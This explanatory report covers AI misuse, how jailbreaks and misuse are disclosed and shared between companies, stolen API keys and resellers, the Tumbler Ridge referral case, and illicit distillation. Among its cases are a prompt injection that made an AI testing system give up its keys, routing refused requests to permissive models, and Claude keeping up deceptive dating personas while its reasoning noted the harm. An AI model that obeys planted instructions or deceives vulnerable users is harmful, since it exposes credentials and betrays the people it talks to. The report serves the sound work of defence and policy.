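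After the Fable episode, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish their findings once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome these terms and want the same for other dangers. They suspect that Anthropic chose more open rules for cyber because of outside pressure rather than greater risk.

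The cyber programme does not pay researchers. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier argument, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if legitimate channels do not pay them well.

Companies also grade the reports they receive, often by rules that researchers cannot see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Fear of lawsuits may make matters worse, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue.

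The common scale addresses part of this criticism. If the rules are public, an outside expert can score the same jailbreak and challenge the company's result. The rules also stop the company from playing down a finding by lowering its calculated level. But the company still chooses the four scores used in the calculation, and a zero for capability gain decides the result on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and suggest adding an appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

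They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would then keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the companies repaired their filters. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

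With a clearinghouse, the report of the bypass would have reached officials with a severity grade from someone other than Anthropic or one of its investors. Fable 5 might still have gone offline, because officials would have heard about the bypass within days of the release either way.

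## OpenAI's misuse reports and the limits of one company's view

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft acted together against accounts linked to governments, and OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse. Microsoft's large security business tracks hacking groups by their servers and methods, while OpenAI had the groups' conversations with its models. Google has both kinds of evidence in-house. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which probably made sharing evidence easier than it would be between rivals.

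Microsoft also published a set of categories for how attackers use large language models, such as "LLM-assisted social engineering". OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, still uses them. By then OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, and a growing number seemed to be using several companies' models. When a network does this, a competitor may have the evidence OpenAI lacks, or nobody may have it.

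### A surveillance tool that ran on another model

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company named "Peer Review". The operators wrote in Chinese, worked during Chinese office hours and used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls to protest about human rights in China, and report them to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents.

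OpenAI learned what powered the surveillance tool because one operator asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The same operator mentioned two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, in code that seemed intended for analysing malware. OpenAI saw no sign that the surveillance tool ran on OpenAI's own models, and it could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

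Meta may not have known any more than OpenAI did. The code ran Llama through Ollama, a program that people use to run models on their own machines. If the operators ran Llama on their own machines, their prompts never reached Meta, and no AI company could observe the tool in use. The social media platforms might have noticed someone collecting posts in bulk, but they would not have known why. OpenAI banned the accounts the operators had used to get debugging help from ChatGPT, but this could not stop the tool, which did not need ChatGPT to run.

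### Videos, phishing and a familiar actor

In October 2025 OpenAI reported the return of "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation it had exposed a year earlier. The operators asked ChatGPT for a video script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and asked it to turn each piece into a video prompt, apparently for use in another company's model. OpenAI then found a TikTok video praising Russian forces in Africa whose images matched the prompts, but it could not tell which service had made the video. Unless the operators ran a video model themselves, another company received those prompts, and a request for a few seconds of soldiers in Africa would probably have looked to that company like ordinary film-making.

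Outside researchers also corrected OpenAI's view of this operation. OpenAI had rated the operation's reach partly on its apparent partnerships with British websites. Other researchers and VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign online propaganda, found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add articles without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then revised its rating.

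In a second case, a Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and work on malware. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described a group that behaved similarly, and at least one email address linked to a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The group asked ChatGPT how it could use DeepSeek to read websites, compile a list of targets and write content tailored to each. OpenAI does not know whether the group went ahead. If it did so through DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen the group preparing a mass campaign, while OpenAI saw only the research for it.

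Both of these cases lack evidence from another company. OpenAI once got such evidence when Anthropic published a detailed report on a propaganda operation that it had banned from Claude in early 2025. OpenAI recognised the actor as the one behind "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted the year before, and credited the report for the match. But by then both companies had banned the accounts they knew about, so the match improved their understanding of the actor more than it protected anyone.

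### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) centres on one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The proposed campaign included negative comments about her and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

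The status report named hashtags that the team claimed to have launched, so OpenAI's investigators searched for them. They found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, along with cartoons that OpenAI's models did not seem to have made. Hardly anyone had looked at them. On one YouTube channel, the most popular video had four views. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the team's accounts in the first few days.

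The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI could confirm parts of these reports. The user described a website that exposed dissidents' personal details, and its name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese propaganda network in 2024. The user also described a fake obituary for a living dissident, which matched a 2023 news report by Voice of America. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about offline harassment or the claim that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines.

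The social media companies must have seen the fake accounts, since they removed many of them. If local models wrote the posts, no AI company saw them being written. OpenAI learned so much only because the user polished reports with ChatGPT. If the user had done that with a local model too, OpenAI would have known about little more than a refused request. OpenAI found out about "Peer Review" in a similar way, through sales pitches and a request for debugging. What OpenAI knows about state operations therefore depends heavily on operators carelessly using ChatGPT for their office work.

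In another case from the same report, three companies probably each held part of the evidence. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account used to write articles and posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Facebook pages posing as African news outlets published some of the posts, and news websites ran articles under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. Meta had the pages, OpenAI had the drafts and the instructions from the user's manager, and Google presumably had the image requests. Meta removed the pages and OpenAI banned the account, but OpenAI does not say whether it told Google.

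### Why splitting a task hides it

In a hypothetical fraud, a criminal advertises other people's flats, collects deposits from would-be tenants and disappears. The criminal divides the work among four companies' models.

| Company | Request | Honest people who ask for the same |
|---|---|---|
| A | List flats for sale in a city, with addresses and descriptions | Buyers, estate agents |
| B | Write a friendly advert for a flat to rent | Landlords |
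| C | Build a web page that takes a deposit | Letting agents, small hotels |
| D | Translate replies to people who want to see a flat | Landlords with foreign tenants |

A company that saw all four requests could notice that somebody else was selling the flats in the rental adverts, but none of the four companies can notice this alone because each request is ordinary.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence companies lose when a criminal splits the requests among them. Suppose one user in 100,000 runs this fraud, and each of the four requests is 20 times as common among the fraudsters as among everyone else. A company that sees one request should put the chance of fraud at about 1 in 5,000. A company that sees all four can multiply the ratios to get 160,000, which raises the chance to about 62%. If the criminal runs one step on a home computer, the remaining three companies would reach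 only about 7%, even if they pooled everything they had. The real combined figures would be lower, because an honest letting agent who makes one of these requests is also more likely to make the others.

At 1 in 5,000, no company has a reason to investigate, let alone to warn a competitor. Agreements to share findings help only after a company has found something. The companies would also have to work out that four accounts with different names, email addresses and payment cards belong to one person.

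Attackers can also split a task between a model and their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for Russian-speaking criminals, they asked for components instead, such as code that reads passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls into this "gray zone" of dual-use requests, so it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour on its service.

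An AI company sees the middle of an operation, between the attacker's use of services such as email and web hosting to set it up and the platforms where victims see the result. Companies that see other stages can fill in some of what the AI company misses. After OpenAI shared its findings about a romance scam with other companies, Meta traced the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. In another case, a lead from Meta helped OpenAI ban accounts that may have belonged to a different Cambodian scam.

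A company can share useful evidence without understanding the whole operation. While investigating accounts potentially linked to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses in the users' code that led to unknown malicious programs. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now reliably detect the programs. This is one of the few cases in OpenAI's reports where shared evidence led to a protection that outsiders could test.

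### What OpenAI changed, and what it found later in 2026

OpenAI describes its own changes only briefly. In October 2025 it wrote that its safety teams use the findings to improve detection, the rules for its models and the models' behaviour. It did not name a filter it had changed after a particular case or give detection rates before and after the change.

Other evidence suggests that attackers changed their methods. VIGINUM found that "Stop News" used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports, although the operation continued and experimented with video. Scammers began asking ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. A filter or reader relying on that sign would now miss their messages.

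OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed new data centres for higher electricity prices. The other attacked US tariffs, and X accounts connected to it falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but did produce other comments and cartoons for the campaigns. Few people engaged with the posts. OpenAI could not say why the operators had chosen American models when other Chinese teams favoured local ones. OpenAI has its own interest in this subject because it needs data centres and was a target of the second campaign, though it acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate.

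OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The AI use was a small, visible part of the campaign, and the investigators had to find the rest outside ChatGPT.

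The gap was even wider in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed it in Category 5 of a six-level scale for the reach of propaganda, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A propaganda filter on ChatGPT would have found little of that material, because people had written it.

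### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In these cases OpenAI lacked evidence that others had, but before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, it did not pass on evidence of its own. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and employees reviewed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that over several days she had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account that month.

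In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules required before it told the police. That rule makes sense for someone who types out a plan, but a person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot whom they will attack, how and when.

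The police had information that OpenAI lacked. AJC (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar had a history of contacts with the police over her mental health. An officer who knew that history might have read the conversations differently from an OpenAI reviewer, though nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. The company's existing system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary did not say when she had opened the account or how it had escaped detection. In September 2026 Mother Jones published an article about her conversations. ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge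 shooter* (2026). Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources, so how she got back in remains unclear. Other banned users return through stolen or resold access.

### How the referral rules changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its rules "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour helped with hard cases. Under these rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. Global News asked the company when the rules had changed and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed them between the ban and the shooting, it could have checked its recent bans against the new rules, but apparently it either did not or missed this account.

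The Logic reported that Canadian ministers told OpenAI to make changes quickly or face legislation. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The company faces several lawsuits over the shooting.

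More changes followed in the autumn. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the new rules have increased referrals. The total also does not show how often the police found a real threat.

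### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lowering the threshold for telling the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he worries that a general duty to report would force companies to watch their users more closely, and that people who had done nothing wrong could face police investigations. He also doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots, because technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. The same standard could presumably cover nearly everything people write.

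Referrals also have the same problem as filters. Real attackers are so rare that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users were planning violence and reviewers wrongly referred only one in 100,000 of the others, the police would receive the names of about 1,000 people who posed no threat, such as novelists or teenagers with a morbid sense of humour. A wrong referral can bring armed officers to someone's door, which is much more serious than the few minutes a programmer loses when a filter wrongly blocks a request for code.

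Geist wants the law to start by requiring companies to publish the standards they use to decide when to go beyond a ban, along with yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could set common ones. OpenAI has moved some way towards this kind of transparency. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

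His objection is stronger against a law that makes companies report anything suspicious than against a referral in a case like this one. Employees had already read Van Rootselaar's conversations, found them alarming enough to ban her and debated calling the police. A rule limited to such accounts would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every worrying message. To judge whether even the narrower rule justifies the loss of privacy, the public would need to know how many of OpenAI's referrals led the police to a real danger and how many led them to somebody harmless.

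## Attackers who use stolen keys and resold access

A business that builds on an AI model usually reaches it with an access key, a string of characters that its software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the business's expense. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, many of which used stolen keys or resold accounts. A ban works best when the account belongs to the person misusing it, but these accounts often belonged to a victim or to a middleman with many customers.

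### What a thief gains from a key

A thief can resell a stolen key or use it for free computing and cover. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Criminals also use the computing for further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on their forums.

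Bans work poorly against stolen keys because the thief's requests are mixed in with a real customer's. Suppose a firm's customer-service software sends a model 100,000 requests a day, and a thief with the firm's key adds 1,000 requests for help with break-ins. Traffic rises by only 1%, which looks like a slightly busier day. A classifier may still flag some of the requests, but the account belongs to a real company that pays its bills. If the provider bans the account, the firm's customer service stops working and the thief moves on to another key.

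Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage to the firm, but the thief may still be inside its systems and able to take the replacement. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment for it, created new keys and logins in their victims' accounts to keep their access after the victims replaced the old ones. The provider therefore needs the victim's help to find the leak. Anthropic says it worked with victims, authorities and other companies in this case.

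A provider could also compare each key's traffic with that key's past use. If a key for customer-service software starts being used to scan networks, it may have been stolen. This would work less well for keys held by a company that sells a coding assistant, because the company's customers might ask for almost anything.

### From exposed keys to resellers

Many keys leak because developers leave them in public code, phone apps or websites. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and passwords. Other thieves use malware that copies saved logins from people's browsers. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes a study by the login company Okta of one collection of stolen data posted on the messaging service Telegram. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained several dozen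 access keys and thousands of session tokens that still worked. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one needs neither the password nor the second login check. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, so the study does not show how many people had their access to an AI service stolen.

Brokers sell working keys and tokens to resellers, who pool them. The reseller's software forwards each customer's request through one of the pooled accounts. When an account reaches its spending limit or the provider closes it, the reseller replaces it with another. Some resellers also open fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit.

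The resulting prices are far below what providers charge. Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a service called Jet Night charges about the same for a month of unlimited use, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers do not offer in China. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao.

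Many buyers probably just want cheap help with code, but they take a risk. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic labelled GTG-50021 advertised discounted Claude access and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to companies that train competing models.

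Resale makes it harder for a provider to judge an account by its behaviour. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. To investigate an account like this, the provider must first separate the customers' conversations. Counting flags per account normally helps to reduce false alarms, but it is less reliable when many people share an account, because their flags are counted together. It is also less reliable when an attacker switches between a hundred keys, because no single key may ever receive enough flags.

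### A month on other people's keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks, and the software companies that serve them. The campaign, which Anthropic labelled GTG-50029, lasted a month and used only stolen keys.

The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. It then rotated requests among the working keys so that its traffic blended in with the key owners' own. Payment and identity checks do little to stop this because the owner of each key has already passed them.

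The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. They stole about 140,000 records from one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of those records listed people's political opinions. Working alone, the hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic considers this one of its clearest cases of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

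Anthropic published the hacktivist's internet addresses and domains. Other AI companies can search their records for those addresses, and a match would be especially suspicious if requests from one address had used several customers' keys. The addresses will lose their value once the hacktivist changes them, but a provider can also look for an unknown attacker by checking whether one address, or one distinctive way of working, appears on the keys of unconnected customers. The experimental monitor that Brown and colleagues built, which groups similar requests from all users, could help find such a pattern. Some matches will be innocent, such as those from a contractor who works for several companies.

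### Thirty AI companies in four days

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, broke into hotel-booking and financial companies before it began targeting the AI industry. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

Its first known victim there was a vendor with an automated system for testing AI. The attackers planted hidden instructions that made the system hand over the passwords and keys it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. They immediately began using those keys instead of their own to continue attacking the vendor and other targets.

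A provider that noticed the misuse would have seen only its own key, but the vendor could have cancelled all the keys at once if somebody had told it about the theft. A call to the victim may therefore protect more providers than a report to each of them. Anthropic does not say whom it contacted in this case.

The attackers next used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, or about one every three hours. To any one company, the attack would have looked isolated. A warning would have had to reach the later targets within hours to protect them, and few companies investigate an attack that fast.

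The attackers tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. They never broke into Anthropic's own systems, and the stolen keys all came from customers.

Anthropic published the internet addresses the attackers used, but the weakness they exploited is more useful to know about because other criminals can exploit it too. Anthropic advises protecting AI keys, and any systems that connect to AI models, as carefully as the passwords to a company's live systems. Keeping working keys out of testing systems also prevents attackers from stealing them there.

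The same operation also got around identity checks by sending people to imitation verification pages that passed their details to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check, and the attackers took over the verified session. AI companies that ask suspicious users for identification could face the same trick.

### Dating apps that used several companies' models

A Chinese app studio that Anthropic labelled GTG-15001 ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as having only human members. About three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to pay for more.

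The studio used Claude to write the personas' side of the conversations, about 2.4 million messages in the two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to appear in the apps, checked photos, and rated faces for attractiveness. A third model edited profile pictures. The paid workers did what the personas could not, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that everyone was real.

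Almost nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, its written reasoning mentioned the harm, such as when a user described a serious illness or acute distress, but it still replied as the persona. Anthropic could use reasoning like this as a signal in offline monitoring, even when the reply seems harmless.

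The companies behind the other models had even less evidence of misuse, because suggesting a reply or editing a portrait is an everyday task. Anthropic told them what it had found. It also gave Apple and Google the names of the publishers in their app stores and explained how the apps hid features from the stores' reviewers. Apple and Google could act on this even if the studio switched AI models, because the studio still needed the stores to reach its users. Anthropic does not report how any of these companies responded.

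Anthropic also published the apps' domains, package names and brand names. The studio can change all of these, and it had already varied its apps' code to keep the stores from linking them. The studio would find it harder to run the same business without thousands of personas that deny being automated and follow the same sequence of conversational stages. A filter for this pattern would need evidence from outside the chat, such as an app's advertising, because honest companion apps also tell a model to stay in character.

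### Tips from outside

Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station that Wagner had set up in 2017. Most of it looked like the work of a local journalist, and the user told Claude to remove stylistic signs of AI writing.

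The user also had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic put the operation in the fourth of six categories for reach because the station broadcast the material every day.

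INPACT's investigators knew who owned the station and who worked on the operation, which Anthropic could not have learned from the articles alone. Their reporting prompted Anthropic's review and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic then removed the account and built automated detection based on how the operation behaved. It has not published the detection rules, but they could draw on the templates and standing instructions that the user relied on day after day. A new account that used them would stand out even with a different name and address.

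In a similar case, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Anthropic searched its own records and found an account writing political posts in batches of exactly 50, meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Unlike in the "A2Z" case, the tip led directly to a new ban, and Anthropic built detection for this behaviour too.

The Kenyan case also shows how a behavioural signature can flag the wrong people. The user promoted shops with the same template, and marketing agencies often ask for posts in batches. A detector that looked only for requests for 50 short posts on one subject would flag many of these agencies, so it would also need to check for another sign, such as the instruction to make a political campaign look spontaneous.

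### Malware that changes when defenders detect it

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor whose AI agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It was particularly interested in military drones and stole the software for one drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

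Security companies normally respond to new malware by publishing its fingerprint. That used to force attackers to spend time and money on a new version. GTG-20006 automated that work, and its other workflows registered new domains and set up servers for phishing. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get around a detection faster than defenders can develop and distribute it.

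Some of the malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so even if a security company identified the latest version immediately, its warning would not reach those computers.

Old indicators can still help find past attacks. An embassy that receives a list of GTG-20006's domains can search last year's records to learn whether the group got in, even if the group has since changed domains. To stop the next attack, the embassy would do better to look for the group's methods. The group often tricked people into approving a login to their cloud email and then registered its own devices in the victim's organisation. An administrator can watch for this no matter which malware the group uses.

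It also took over systems that manage hotel Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its case. A hotel company that had read Microsoft's description could have looked for the same kind of tampering without having a fingerprint for any version of the malware.

The group used Claude to modify malware that security companies had flagged, so Anthropic could see new versions before those companies did. Developers sometimes change a harmless program because an antivirus product has wrongly blocked it, but few automatically rebuild programs that steal passwords. A provider that recognises this pattern can ban the user and warn security companies about a new version before the group deploys it. The group could avoid this by running a model on its own computers.

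### What the responses had in common, and what happened next

Anthropic banned accounts in all these operations, but the rest of its response depended on the case. For the hacking campaigns, it published technical traces and said in general terms that it had improved its safeguards. For the dating apps, it contacted the companies that could block other parts of the business. For the propaganda operations in the Central African Republic and Kenya, it reported building detectors based on the users' behaviour.

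| Case | Specific evidence | General pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist, GTG-50029 | Internet addresses, domains | One way of working on many unrelated customers' keys |
| Attacks on AI companies, GTG-50020 | Internet addresses | A vendor's key suddenly used for break-ins elsewhere |
| Dating apps, GTG-15001 | Domains, app names, store publishers | Thousands of personas that deny being automated |
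| Central African propaganda | Names of outlets and channels | Reused templates, instructions to hide signs of AI writing |
| Russian espionage, GTG-20006 | Names and traces of malware | Repeated rebuilding of malware after detection |

The patterns in the last column are based on Anthropic's descriptions of the cases and are not its detection rules. A company would have to test them against honest users before using them, but unlike the specific evidence, they can catch people nobody has identified yet.

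Anthropic's fullest account of what happened after a ban concerns a biology case. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was planned for a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

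Investigators traced the request to a platform that let dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate use AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the researchers were reaching Claude through business partners whose agreements prevented conversations from being stored.

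The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and it had an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic's classifier cannot act on requests it never receives. Anthropic shared its findings, which gave the other companies a chance to look for this traffic, but it does not report whether they blocked it.

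Anthropic recognised the operator after it returned, so its investigators must have had evidence other than the old accounts. But one case does not show how often Anthropic recognises returning operators, because it could not have reported on those it missed.

Elsewhere, Anthropic offers only scattered evidence about its safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. In another case, filters on the stronger models restricted a researcher working on bird flu to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic believes provided much less help. These safeguards were already in place, so neither case is evidence that the changes Anthropic made after these investigations worked.

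To judge the new detectors, outsiders would need to know how many returning users the detectors caught, how quickly, and how many harmless accounts they flagged. For stolen keys, the most useful figure would be the time from a thief's first request until the provider or owner cuts off the key. Anthropic gives only rough durations for two cases: about three weeks for a key that ShinyHunters affiliates used and a month for the hacktivist's campaign.

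## Copying campaigns against Claude and joint detection by rival companies

Some of the heaviest users of fake accounts and resold access are other AI companies, which collect Claude's answers in bulk to train competing models. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of this in February 2026 and seven in September. Rival American providers have reportedly begun comparing evidence to catch them.

### Ordinary and illicit distillation

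Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher", so that it learns to answer in the same way. To make a small model that repairs software, for example, a developer could have a large, capable teacher solve 100,000 programming problems, then discard the solutions that fail their tests and train the student on the rest.

AI companies regularly distil their own models to get versions that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) explains that they may also distil another developer's model if its licence allows it. A company distilling its own model can use the model's internal numbers as well as its text. An outsider usually has only the text, so the result depends heavily on how many answers they can collect.

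Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model without permission. Chinese labs usually reach Claude through resellers who use stolen keys or accounts opened with stolen cards. The copying harms Anthropic commercially because the other lab gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for a fraction of the cost.

Providers also treat copying as a safety problem because the copy may lack the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers, probes and account bans are part of its service, so a lab cannot copy them by collecting Claude's answers. The copy could in principle learn Claude's refusals, but a lab that wants programming skill collects working code, so its training examples will contain few refusals. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the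 collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because the model also learns general reasoning ability.

The copying lab can still add its own safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures reports how the accused labs' models respond to dangerous requests, so they don't show how unsafe those copies are. The risk is greater if a lab lets anyone download its model. Meserole (2026) warned Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony as director of the Forum, that attackers can then use the copied abilities without facing any provider's safeguards.

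### How Anthropic's figures grew

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

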